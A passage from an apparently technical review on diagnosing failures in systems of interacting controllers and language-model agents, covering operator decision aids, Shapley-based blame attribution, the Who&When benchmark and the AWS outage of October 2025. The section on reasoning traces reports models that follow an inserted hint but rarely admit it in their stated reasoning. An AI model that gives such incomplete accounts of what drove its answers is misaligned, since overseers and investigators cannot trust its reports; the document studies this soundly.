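The data hall is a harder case for the defenders because its failure violates no energy balance. Even as the swings grew, the heat from the servers would always equal the heat removed by the fans plus the heat warming the air. Conservation laws do not determine the scheduler's rule, the fans' rule or the delay between them. A good display could show that the hall had enough total cooling and that the load was swinging between aisles. To find out why the load was swinging, the operator would also need to know the rules that the scheduler and the fans follow, which explanations of individual controllers provide.

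Designers also have to keep a relational display up to date. *Ecological interface design and computer network management* (Duez and Vicente, 2005) studied the method on networks, where people may add or remove devices at any time. A display that shows outdated connections could mislead an operator more than a plain list of readings would.

### Earlier warning of the same alarms

Adhitya and colleagues tested whether operators diagnose faults better if they get the usual information sooner. Their program, Early Warning, predicts alarms before they sound. Sixty-one chemical engineering students supervised a simulated distillation column, which separates lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. The column had 23 measured quantities, eight of which had alarms. In each task, a fault occurred, such as a pump failure or loss of the column's feed, and the student chose a diagnosis from nine options.

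Each student did two scored tasks with Early Warning and two without. The predictions appeared about 28 seconds before the alarms on average, and the students used them. The average time to reach a diagnosis was 124 seconds with Early Warning and 144 without it, a statistically significant difference. But the diagnoses were no more accurate. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong answer from the right area of the column scored 0.5. The average score was 0.65 with Early Warning and 0.70 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The statistical test assumed the two sets of results came from different people, so it is only approximate.

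Adhitya and colleagues suggest that accuracy did not improve because the students received the same information, only earlier. Two pairs of faults in the simulation support this explanation. A loss of hot oil and a dirty reboiler, the part that heats the bottom of the column, set off the same three alarms in the same order, so students could tell them apart only by checking whether the oil flow had dropped to zero. A loss of cooling water and a dirty condenser also set off identical alarms. The researchers accepted either answer for this pair because the column had no cooling water meter, which made the two faults impossible to tell apart.

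Early Warning may even have harmed the weakest students. The 20 with the lowest total scores averaged 0.46 without it and 0.29 with it, while the best 21 averaged 0.94 either way. The researchers formed these groups after seeing the scores and reported no statistical test of the drop, so it may not be real. With Early Warning, 89% of the weaker students' clicks went to readings relevant to the fault, compared with 78% without it. If the drop is real, these students looked at the right readings more often but still reached the wrong conclusions. Explanations that direct an operator's attention to important sensors could have the same problem.

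### AI advice in a simulated control room

A program can use relations to make its own diagnosis and recommend what to do, instead of showing the relations to the operator. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested such a program with 48 volunteers, mostly students, who ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. All the volunteers had on-screen procedures, and 25 also had the program's advice.

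The program uses a dynamic influence diagram, a network in which probabilities link each quantity to the ones that affect it, now and a few moments later. The diagram also includes the actions available to the operator and how bad each possible result would be. The researchers built it from expert knowledge, mostly the plant's physical equations.

In the first scenario, the automatic control of nitrogen flowing into a methanol tank fails, and the pressure in the tank drops. The program detects that the flow is low even though the control is on automatic, which normally keeps it higher. It diagnoses a failed control valve and recommends switching to manual, with a flow of between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A learned controller then proposes an exact value, in this case 5.6, which the program passes on only if it is within that range.

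The second scenario looks the same at first, but the main nitrogen supply has failed. The program starts with the same diagnosis. When the conflict is still there ten seconds later, it changes the diagnosis and recommends the backup supply. It combines several readings and checks a hypothesis, much as an operator with a good relational display might.

People with the program acted sooner. In the first scenario, they switched the valve to manual after 107 seconds on average, compared with 276 seconds for people without it. In the second, the averages were 63 and 267 seconds. In the third, which involved a failed temperature controller and a flood of alarms, the averages were 117 and 190 seconds, but times varied so much that the difference was not significant.

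However, the people with the program seem to have understood the plant less well. The researchers interrupted each scenario three times to ask participants what was happening, what they planned to do and what result they expected. These questions test situation awareness, a person's grasp of a system's current state and where it is heading. The group with the program scored significantly lower overall. But on a questionnaire after each scenario, they rated their own awareness about as highly as the other group did, so they may not have realised how much they were missing.

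*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) evidently analyses the same trial. Eye-tracking data showed that during a critical alarm, people with the program looked mainly at its suggestions and less at the procedures, which may explain their lower awareness. They also set the controls closer to the prescribed values, but the final consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups.

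The summaries of both papers are more favourable than their results. Mietkiewicz and colleagues write in their summary that the program reduced workload. The overall workload score did not differ between the groups, although people with the program felt less frustrated. Abbas and colleagues report an increase in situational awareness in their summary, but their data contradict this.

Even the faster reactions are weak evidence of better diagnosis. The researchers measured how soon people took a particular step, and the program had just told one group to take it. A person could follow the advice without knowing what had failed. This is fine if the advice is right, but the trial did not test what people would do if it were wrong. Lower awareness would matter most then, because the operator would have to notice the mistake and take over. All three scenarios also began with a part failing, so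 the trial did not show how the program would handle an interaction between working controllers.

The trial was part of a larger experiment with 92 people, described in *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025). Its four groups had increasing support, from unsorted alarms and paper procedures to AI advice. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports observations of the group with AI advice, which suggest that two good sources of guidance can be worse than one. Many participants preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI advice, and some turned to the advice only when they were short of time. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought that the two conflicted. Their performance suffered, and they stopped using the AI advice.

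### Explaining a program that diagnoses faults

An operator who relies on a diagnostic program may want to know how it reached its conclusion. The program only reads the plant's data, so its explanation shows why it chose one diagnosis over another, whereas a controller's explanation gives the reason for an action that changed the plant. The two kinds of program are easy to confuse, as the operators in mining and paper-making did when they thought a forecasting model was adjusting the process.

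*Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) explains a diagnostic program for the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a standard test since 1993. The plant has 41 measurements, 12 control settings and 20 predefined faults. The program is a neural network that identifies the fault from a sequence of measurements and control settings.

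They applied two methods of feature attribution to it. Integrated gradients compares the actual readings, *x*, with a set of baseline readings, *x*′. It moves all the readings gradually from the baseline to their actual values and adds up how strongly the program's output, *F*, responds to each one along the way. The score for reading *i* is

(*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ) d*α*,

where *α* is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the actual readings. The other method, SHAP, comes from game theory. It supplies the readings to the program one at a time, notes how much the output changes when each one arrives, and averages the changes over every possible order.

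Both methods can hide an interaction. For example, suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ are each 1 when a reading is abnormal and 0 when it is normal. One program outputs *x*₁ × *x*₂, so it reports a fault only when both readings are abnormal. Another outputs (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2, so each reading counts separately. When both readings are abnormal, both programs output 1 and both methods score each reading 0.5 for either program, so the operator cannot tell from the scores whether the combination mattered.

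On the Tennessee Eastman process, the two methods agreed on most faults, and their scores usually pointed to a sensible part of the plant. When the supply of one raw material failed, for example, both identified the setting of the valve that feeds it. For faults that affect the reactor, the same three quantities stood out: the reactor's temperature, its cooling-water temperature and its cooling-water valve setting.

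An operator who knows that the trouble is around the reactor can decide where to send a technician and which other equipment can wait, but still doesn't know what the technician should do. Faults that directly affect the reactor include cooling water arriving at the wrong temperature, a sticking cooling-water valve and a change in how well the reactor transfers heat. Each needs a different repair, although the important quantities are the same. The program's diagnosis distinguishes between these faults, but the explanation gives the operator little help in checking the diagnosis.

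The plant's own controllers add to the difficulty because, as Gravanis and colleagues point out, the control system responds to most disturbances by changing the reactor's temperature and operation. A high score for the cooling-water valve may therefore mean that the valve caused the problem, or that a controller is moving it to correct a problem elsewhere. An explanation of that controller, together with a record of which quantity changed first, would help operators tell these two cases apart.

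Integrated gradients and SHAP disagreed about four faults. In one, the composition of a feed stream varied at random. Integrated gradients ranked the reactor's cooling-water temperature and valve highest, while SHAP ranked the work done by a compressor and the temperature of the cooling water leaving the separator highest. Gravanis and colleagues consider SHAP more informative here because the two quantities it ranked highest had moved further from normal, and they expect larger disturbances closer to the cause. But none of the four quantities measures the composition of the feed, so an operator who saw both explanations would have two places to look and would not find the cause in either.

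The network was 99% accurate on this fault, so a correct diagnosis can come with an explanation that points away from the cause. Gravanis and colleagues judged the explanations by their own knowledge of the process and did not test them on operators. They also studied only predefined faults. A classifier of this kind can normally choose only among the faults in its training data, so it may mislabel an unforeseen interaction as a familiar fault. Either attribution method would still produce a list of important sensors for the wrong diagnosis. A mass or energy balance does not depend on a predefined list of faults, so an operator could use it to check whether the diagnosis explains the plant's behavior.

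## Methods that trace a failure through several agents

SHAP scores a program's inputs, and the mathematics behind it can also divide responsibility for an accident among several agents. Other methods trace a failure from one agent to the next. The agents can be plant controllers, but many in the tests below are language models working in a team.

### Sharing a loss among agents

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings fairly among its members, and it works equally well for losses. Suppose a system has *n* agents. Let *v*(*S*) be the loss when only the agents in group *S* act as they did in the accident, while the others do something harmless instead. Agent *i*'s share of the loss is

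*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out agent *i*. |*S*| is the number of agents in the group, and *n*! means *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. The first bracket is the fraction of all joining orders in which exactly the agents in *S* come before *i*. The second is the extra loss when agent *i* joins the group. An agent's share is therefore its extra loss averaged over all joining orders.

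Suppose that ten servers in the data hall shut down, and engineers rerun the afternoon in a simulation, treating all the fans as one agent. No servers shut down if the scheduler splits the jobs evenly, or if the fans run at a fixed speed that can cool a full aisle, however the scheduler moves the jobs. Ten shut down only when both controllers behave as they really did. If the engineers restore the controllers' real behaviour one at a time, the first adds no shutdowns and the second adds ten. Averaged over the two possible orders, each controller's share is five.

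Like the SHAP scores for a diagnostic program, these equal shares do not show whether the combination mattered. Two unrelated faults that each shut down five servers would also get five each. The operator would have to repair both of those faults, whereas in the data hall a change to either controller would save all ten servers. The simulated losses do distinguish the two cases, if the operator combines them differently:

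*v*(both) − *v*(scheduler alone) − *v*(fans alone) + *v*(neither).

This is 10 in the data hall and 10 − 5 − 5 + 0 = 0 for the unrelated faults. An operator who suspects an interaction failure needs this number more than the shares, but every pair of controllers has its own number.

Zhu and colleagues raise a more basic objection to Shapley values. In many systems of AI agents, the parts form a chain in which one part perceives, another plans and another uses tools. Without the part that perceives, the planner has nothing to plan with, so most groups of parts fail or have no meaningful result. Zhu and colleagues add that such parts multiply one another's effects, so nobody can divide the performance into independent contributions.

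The formula can still be used despite the point about multiplication, because it applies to any pattern of losses, including the one in the data hall. The point about missing parts is less serious in a plant, where an operator can hold a fan at a fixed speed or put a valve on manual. But somebody has to choose the fixed speed, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose the engineers instead fix the fans at a low speed that can cool at most half the hall's work in each aisle. The scheduler then causes all ten shutdowns on its own, because it puts more than half the work in one aisle. Its share rises to ten, and both the fans' share and the number that revealed the interaction fall to zero.

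The amount of computation also grows rapidly with the number of controllers. Two controllers form four groups, counting the empty group, but 50 form about 1.1 quadrillion. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) note that researchers already use Shapley values widely to analyse teams of learning agents. Because these values take so much computation, they suggest exploring methods that pass credit backwards through the agents' neural networks, though they do not test this.

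### Following the effect of one action

In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) start from a single action instead of the whole accident. They estimate how much a different action would have changed the outcome, and how much of that change would have come through the agents' later reactions.

Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician accepts the recommendation or overrides it. In one simulated case where the treatment failed, the clinician had accepted a recommendation at step 10 that included mechanical ventilation. The researchers estimate that giving vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead of ventilation at that step would have given the treatment a 0.82 probability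 of success.

This figure does not show how the drugs would have helped. They would have changed the patient's condition directly. They would also have changed what the AI and the clinician saw in later rounds, and so what they did. To separate the two routes, the method compares three versions of the case:

- In the actual case, the clinician orders ventilation and the treatment fails, so the probability of success is 0.
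- In the changed case, the clinician orders vasopressors and everybody reacts to the result. The probability of success is 0.82.
- In the mixed case, the clinician orders ventilation, but afterwards the AI and the clinician take the actions they would have taken in the changed case. The probability of success is about 0.374.

The total effect is then

changed − actual = (mixed − actual) + (changed − mixed),

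or 0.82 = 0.374 + 0.446. The first part passes through the agents' later actions and makes up about 46% of the total. The second part passes through the patient's condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues write the same formula as

*T* = *A* − *R*,

where *T* is the total effect and *A* is the agents' part. *R* is the effect of going from the changed case back to the mixed one, which is −0.446 here.

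A drug may work only if the later treatment changes too. The formula counts any such joint effect in the patient's part, a convention that partly determines the percentages and ensures that the two parts add up to the total. They might not add up if the patient's part were measured in the more obvious way, by ordering vasopressors and having everybody repeat their original later actions.

Triantafyllou and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the agents' part of the effect among them. For each possible group of agents, those in the group react as they would have in the changed case, and the others repeat their recorded actions. No agent has to be removed, so the method avoids the objection about missing parts. Judging by the figures for the sepsis case, the AI's later reactions account for about 27% of the total effect and the clinician's for about 19%. The researchers suggest that this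 division could inform judgements about blame. A clinician who could not have predicted the AI's reactions would then bear 73.5% of the blame for the original choice instead of all of it.

They also divide the part that passes through the patient's condition among the rounds of treatment. A round gets a large share if knowing what would have happened in it would remove much of the uncertainty about this part. In the sepsis case, nearly all of it went to step 13, three steps after the clinician's choice, so an investigator would know which step to study.

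#### The two rooms again

The two heated rooms show what such a decomposition could offer an operator. With a cross-gain of 1.2 and controller 1 running, an extra unit of heat from heater 2 made room 2 colder by 0.44 degrees. The decomposition of this effect is

−0.44 = −1.44 + 1,

where −1.44 is controller 1's reaction and 1 is the heater's direct effect. This is the same information as the relative gain, but in a form that also names the controller that reversed the heater's effect and suggests what to change. However, the calculation needs a model that includes the ducts. If nobody had put the ducts in the model, the decomposition would miss the interaction too.

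#### The causal model it needs

For systems that involve chance, the method requires a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that give each new state from the previous state, the agents' actions and a random term that stands for everything else. Records of past cases are not enough to determine these equations. For example, suppose half of all patients recover with drug A and half recover with drug B. The same patients might recover with either drug, or each drug might cure exactly the patients whom the other would fail. The records would look the same either way, because each patient receives only one drug. But if a patient died after taking drug A, drug B would certainly have failed under the first possibility and certainly have worked under the second.

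Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that a random draw that improves the result of one action never worsens the result of another. This assumption rules out the second account. They also assume that the random terms are independent, and they admit that real systems often violate such assumptions. In a data hall, for instance, a heatwave missing from the model would affect every aisle at once.

In the sepsis simulation, the researchers could not check their estimates because they did not know the true causal model. They repeated the analysis with five other assumptions about which way chance shifts outcomes and reached similar conclusions. In a simpler simulation, where they could calculate the right answers, those answers fell within the estimates' margins of error.

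#### Tests of the decomposition

For the main test, the researchers generated 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions with an estimated effect of at least 0.8. When they measured the clinician's and the AI's effects separately, the sum differed from the joint effect by up to 95%. The Shapley shares always added up to the joint effect, as the mathematics guarantees. The clinician's share fell as the simulated clinician trusted the AI more, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. These results show that the scores behave sensibly, but the experiments did not test whether the scores help a person diagnose anything.

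The simpler simulation shows that an agent can matter to an outcome and still get a zero share of the effect. A language model, the planner, directed two agents that carried coloured objects across a grid to matching destinations. The researchers made one of these agents pick up a green object instead of the pink one it was told to fetch, and the planner responded by sending that agent to a different destination. The planner's share was still zero, because it could change the world only through the other agents' actions. Many plants have a supervisory controller that only sets targets for other controllers. It would get a zero share for the same reason, even if its targets were keeping a harmful cycle going.

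So far the method suits small systems. The tests used a few agents and a few dozen steps, and in the grid, running the language model took more than 90% of the time needed to simulate each alternative. To estimate the Shapley values with fewer evaluations, Triantafyllou and colleagues point to a sampling method that needs roughly *n*(log *n*)² of them. For 50 agents, this expression is under a thousand, and although the true number may be several times larger, it is far below a quadrillion.

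### Who&When, a test of automated diagnosis

An investigator has to choose an action to examine before using the decomposition. In a long record, finding that action may take most of the effort. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find it.

The Who&When dataset contains logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several language-model agents worked together, for example by browsing websites and reading files to answer a question. An algorithm designed all of the systems except Magentic-One, a system of five agents that engineers built by hand. Three experts studied the logs and labelled 184 failures, each with one responsible agent and one decisive step. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were initially unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

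An agent's mistake is decisive if replacing that action with a correct one, and adjusting the later steps to follow from it, would turn the run from a failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the label goes to the earliest.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to find the agent and the step in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table gives averages over both types of system and over trials with and without the correct answer to the original question.

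| How the model read the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Different methods scored best on agents and on steps, and the best score for steps was barely above chance. The method that read the whole log found the right agent in more than half of cases but the right step in fewer than one in ten. An agent usually acts many times in one log, so a program can pick the wrong step and still get credit for the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. The 53.5% score for agents therefore overstates how well the program diagnosed failures.

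Accuracy at identifying the right step fell as logs grew longer, to nearly zero for the longest of the Magentic-One logs, which ran from 5 to 130 steps. A control room that runs many controllers for an afternoon would produce far longer records. The methods did better when Zhang, Yin and colleagues accepted near misses. On the Magentic-One logs, the method that read the whole log came within five steps of the right one in 43% of cases, which could save an investigator some reading.

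Models designed for longer reasoning gave mixed results. When reading the Magentic-One logs one step at a time, OpenAI's o1 found the right step in 13.8% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 6.9%, compared with 7.9% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's score rose to 12.3% when it first read the whole log to choose an agent and then checked only that agent's steps one by one.

The three methods' mistakes partly cancelled out over many failures, so all three correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents made decisive errors most often. This could help an engineer decide which agent to improve, but it would not help an operator diagnose an individual failure.

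### Newer methods

Recent work tries to improve these scores by working out how information moved between the agents. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, built a method that does this in five stages:

1. It finds the step where the failure became visible, such as the wrong final answer.
2. It turns the log into a map of which step used information from which earlier step.
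3. It works backwards from the visible failure to every step that could have contributed, then forwards again, marking where errors appeared, spread or were corrected. It also searches separately for loops, in which agents keep working on the same problem without making progress.
4. It picks at most two suspects from the spreading errors and two from the loops.
5. A language model judges, for each suspect, whether correcting it would have rescued the task.

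The second stage supplies the kind of relational information that operators need according to the guarded claim, and the search for loops is especially relevant to cases like the data hall. Liao and colleagues report that their method found the decisive step more often than the previous best method, by 3.45 percentage points on the Magentic-One logs and 4.40 points on the others. These gains are modest. The percentages in the original study imply about 58 Magentic-One logs, so 3.45 points amounts to two more correct answers. The last stage is weaker than a real experiment, because the language model judges what a correction would have done and nobody reruns the task.

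*EAGER* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that keeps a library of past failures, because a system with a fixed set of tasks tends to fail in the same few ways. After each agent finishes reasoning, the program compares that reasoning with the library and, if it finds a match, prompts the agent to reconsider. On three systems, it took about five seconds to detect a problem, and its diagnoses had F1 scores of 63%, 70% and 79%. An F1 score combines the share of diagnoses that are right with the share of failures that the program finds.

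These figures can't be compared with the Who&When scores, because the two come from different systems and use different measures. The approach also depends on failures recurring. It could match the data hall's swings the second time they happened, but a new interaction would probably match nothing in the library.

One of the three systems, RCLAgent, is itself a team of language-model agents that diagnoses faults in cloud software, using measurements and request records like those in a data centre. It ranked the right cause first in 28% of cases and among its top three in 62%. With EAGER checking its reasoning, these figures rose to 30% and 66%. An engineer could use the top three suggestions to decide where to look, but could not safely act on the first alone.

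Zhang, Jia and colleagues also examined why RCLAgent failed. In 53% of the failed cases it missed a critical trace (a trace records one request's path through cloud software). In another 42% it made an error when querying the measurements. Most of the failures therefore seem to have come from gathering the evidence rather than combining it. However, the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 19 cases.

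### Why one guilty agent may be the wrong answer

Who&When requires each prediction to name one agent and one step, and later benchmarks have kept this format. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), for example, checks each prediction against one responsible agent and one decisive step. The format makes scoring easy and suits failures that begin with a clear mistake, such as an agent misreading a web page, but it is much less suited to interaction failures.

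Suppose the scheduler in the data hall sends the jobs east at 2:00, the west fans slow down at 2:05, the jobs move west at 2:20, and the servers there shut down at 2:40. Each controller followed its own rule, so strictly there is no mistake to label. A less strict investigator might count any action that could have been changed to prevent the shutdowns. Splitting the jobs evenly at 2:00 would have prevented them, and so would keeping the west fans at a higher speed at 2:05. The scheduler gets the label because it acted first. If the west fans had instead slowed down at 1:55 after a quiet spell, they would get the label, although the same loop would have caused the shutdowns.

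Sometimes no single action is decisive under this definition. If the swings grow from any small disturbance, correcting one action only postpones the shutdowns. For failures that no single correction can fully repair, *DCFA* (2026) selects the action whose correction would reduce the failure most. This may identify a useful emergency action, but the operator would still have to find the loop to prevent the next failure.

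Part of the difficulty comes from how researchers describe these systems. In Who&When, exactly one agent acts at each step, as in a conversation. *StepFinder* (2026) makes the same assumption and, like Who&When, selects the earliest candidate, partly for simplicity. Plant controllers act at the same time and often continuously, so "the earliest step" may depend on the log's sampling rate.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) challenges the assumption that each failure has one correct attribution. It reports that language models attribute failures effectively when researchers sample several answers and compare them with several human perspectives. On this view, the scores on Who&When were near random partly because the test rejected reasonable answers. The experts' doubts about their labels support this criticism. But a test that accepts more answers is also easier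 to pass, and an operator given several plausible attributions still has to decide what to do.

Another approach is to change how agents interact while leaving the agents themselves unchanged. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, propose running a group of agents under controlled conditions and varying who acts first, what each agent can see and how soon, and how much it remembers. If the harmful pattern disappears when one of these features changes, that feature is probably part of the cause. For example, Pierucci and colleagues studied herding among language-model agents on a simulated news feed by separately varying the number of "likes" that agents could see and the position of each item.

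This approach fits the data hall well. Engineers could run a simulation in which the scheduler receives the temperatures without the usual lag. If the swings stopped, they would know the swings depended on the delay, which a label attached to one agent could not show. They would still need a simulation accurate enough to reproduce the swings, and time to run it, so the method is better suited to designing a system or investigating an accident than to an emergency.

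### What reasoning traces and messages add

When the agents are language models, investigators can also read their reasoning traces, which may mention other agents' messages but may not be faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main conditions for faithfulness: the steps in the trace must affect the answer, and the trace must include every important cause.

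The last condition matters most for interactions, and some experiments suggest that models often fail to meet it. Barez and colleagues describe one in which researchers inserted an answer into a question and asked the model to justify its choice. The models usually chose the inserted answer, often when they would have answered differently without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the inserted answer only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that such tests can overstate the problem.

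An inserted hint resembles a message from another agent, since both are outside information that can change what a model does. If agents disclosed each other's influence as rarely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed hints, investigators who relied on traces could rarely trace that influence through several agents. If influence passed through three agents in a row and each disclosed it 25% of the time, independently of the others, all three would disclose it in fewer than 2% of cases. At a disclosure rate of 39%, all three would do so in about 6% of cases.

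Leaving the other agent out of a trace altogether hinders an investigator looking for an interaction more than other kinds of unfaithfulness do. For example, a model may make an arithmetic error in its trace and later use the correct number without mentioning the correction. It may also describe the addition method taught at school when it combined that sort of calculation with remembered patterns. Barez and colleagues regard such traces as partly useful, because the answer can be right even if the account of it is wrong or incomplete.

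Researchers often rely on traces without checking them. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers that involved reasoning traces, and found that 217 depended on the traces to show how a model worked. Of the 37 papers on autonomous systems, 14 did so. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a fixed sign. The trace shows no obstacles ahead, and engineers waste time investigating the wrong fault.

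A trace is more useful for deciding what to check than for establishing what happened. If an agent writes that it moved jobs because another agent asked it to, an investigator can look for the request in the message log. The investigator should check the log even if the trace mentions no other agent, because the log records what passed between the agents even when they later describe it inaccurately. The log can show that a message arrived before an action, but not that the message caused it.

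To test whether a message caused an agent's action, the investigator can rerun the agent with the message removed or altered and see whether it acts differently. Poupart and colleagues suggest similar interventions for agents that have learned to exchange signals people can't read. For messages in ordinary language, they suggest using feature attribution to find the words that most affected the receiving agent. This per-controller explanation would directly help diagnose an interaction, because the input it scores is another agent's output. A single rerun proves little if an agent's behavior involves chance, because the agent may act differently each time. Triantafyllou and colleagues used 100 simulated alternatives to estimate each effect.

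Investigators may also be unable to get the records they need. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems shared by several organisations, and open environments with no central authority. A company that runs its own data hall can keep every controller's log on a common clock and rerun any controller. If the scheduler belongs to a cloud customer and the cooling to a landlord, each may have records of only its own half of the loop.

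## The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies over the internet. It runs its own controllers and keeps their logs, so its engineers are better placed than most to diagnose a failure caused by interactions between them. Late on 19 October 2025, several of its automatic systems in Northern Virginia began to disrupt one another, and restoring normal service took more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes three interactions in enough detail to examine what the engineers could have learned from an explanation of each controller.

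A report on a single case can show that a mechanism occurred and roughly how long people took to diagnose it, but not what they would have done with better explanations. It is also weak evidence of how common such failures are, since AWS commits to publishing these summaries only for major disruptions. The company that had the failure decides what the summary includes. *What caused the large AWS outage?* criticized the summary for not explaining why one program had slowed down, or whether the same thing had happened before.

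As far as AWS describes this automation, engineers wrote all of its rules and none were learned. The outage therefore shows how people coped when they could read a controller's rules, but not how much harder diagnosis becomes when nobody can. The explanations below are reconstructions, and the judgements about whether they would have helped are inferences from the published accounts, not findings by AWS.

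### Two programs and one deleted plan

Other programs find DynamoDB, AWS's database service, by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. The addresses belong to load balancers, which spread incoming traffic across many servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in the region, so AWS updates their directory entries automatically. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a plan that lists the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, each put the plans into the directory, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

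An Enactor checks once, before it starts on a plan, that the plan is newer than the last one applied. That night, one Enactor passed this check and then ran into long delays. Meanwhile, the Planner kept writing plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of the newest. The second Enactor then began its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. At the same time, the first Enactor put its old plan into the directory, overwriting the newer one. At 11:48 PM (all times in this section are Pacific), the clean-up deleted the old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

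Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, later explained the delay in a conference talk, which Kazuya published as an automatic transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The Enactors take turns by means of a lock, and one that fails to get the lock waits before trying again. Usually they all miss out about equally often, but this time the same Enactor missed out several times in a row. Howard used made-up plan numbers, which also serve to write out what each Enactor could truthfully have reported:

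- Enactor 1: "Applied plan 110, because it was newer than the plan in force when the check ran."
- Enactor 2: "Deleted plan 110, because it was much older than plan 145, which this Enactor had just applied."

On its own, the first explanation would probably have reassured an engineer, because it reports a successful check. It would raise suspicion only if it also gave the time of the check. The second, on its own, describes a routine cleanup. An engineer who saw both on the same timeline could come close to a diagnosis, because they would show that one Enactor deleted the plan the other had just applied. The engineer would also have to know that deleting a plan removes the addresses in it.

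Even then, the engineer would have to notice that both explanations referred to the same plan. The real plans had long random identifiers instead of numbers, which Howard said slowed the engineers down as they worked through the night.

The Planner's explanation, perhaps "Wrote plan 146, because capacity had been added", would not have helped operators diagnose the failure, but it might have helped prevent it. Howard said that most new plans dealt with changes that were not urgent, and that with fewer plans no one would ever have discovered the fault. An engineer who had reviewed the Planner's reasons before the outage could have slowed the Planner down.

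One other explanation could have helped on its own. The Enactors were still running, and the next plan should have repaired the directory. But each update also had to record the plan it was replacing, so that an operator could restore it, and the directory accepted either both changes or neither. The plan in force no longer existed, so every update failed. If an Enactor had reported "Could not apply plan 146, because the plan now in force does not exist", the engineers would have known what was wrong and why the automation was not fixing it. They would still have had to find out how the plan had disappeared.

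The directory gave no such warning when a program looked up DynamoDB's name. It returned a successful response containing no addresses, and Howard stressed that the directory service worked normally throughout.

AWS calls the cause a latent defect, and an investigator could reasonably record it as a fault in one component, since the Enactor should have repeated its check before overwriting anything. But the outdated check did harm only because another Enactor had moved far ahead and was cleaning up. *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025), a post on the software reliability blog Surfing Complexity, lists five contributing mechanisms: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record. Engineers had added each one to make the system more reliable or easier to understand.

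The three Enactors were copies of one program, so anyone who fully understood one understood the rules of all three. That was not enough to foresee the failure, which depended on timing. Howard said an ordinary test might run a million times without producing the sequence that caused the failure. After the outage, the team built a formal model, a mathematical description of the system that a computer can use to check every possible order of events. Here, a program could combine the parts, which premise 3 of the sceptical argument says operators cannot do.

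The model also showed that the original design was sound. The fault came from small differences from that design, which engineers introduced as they changed the code over the years. An explanation generated from the design documents would therefore have been convincing but unfaithful, because AWS was no longer running the program they described.

### Leases that expired before the manager could renew them

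Engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses by 2:25 AM, but that repair set off the next failure, in EC2, the service through which AWS rents out virtual servers. A program called the DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease on each physical machine that hosts these servers, and must check the machine every few minutes to keep the lease. The checks use DynamoDB, so they failed while it was unreachable, and the leases gradually ran out. Customers' existing servers kept running, but EC2 would not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

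When DynamoDB recovered, the manager began renewing leases across the region. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse".

A small calculation shows how a program can be constantly busy yet achieve nothing. AWS has not published the real figures, so suppose that 9,000 machines need leases at once, that the manager handles 400 attempts a minute, oldest first, and that each attempt expires after ten minutes. In the first ten minutes, 4,000 machines get leases. The other 5,000 attempts expire, and 5,000 replacements join the back of the queue. If the manager still has to work through the expired attempts, it needs 12.5 minutes to reach the replacements, which have also expired by then. The cycle repeats, so the manager never grants another lease.

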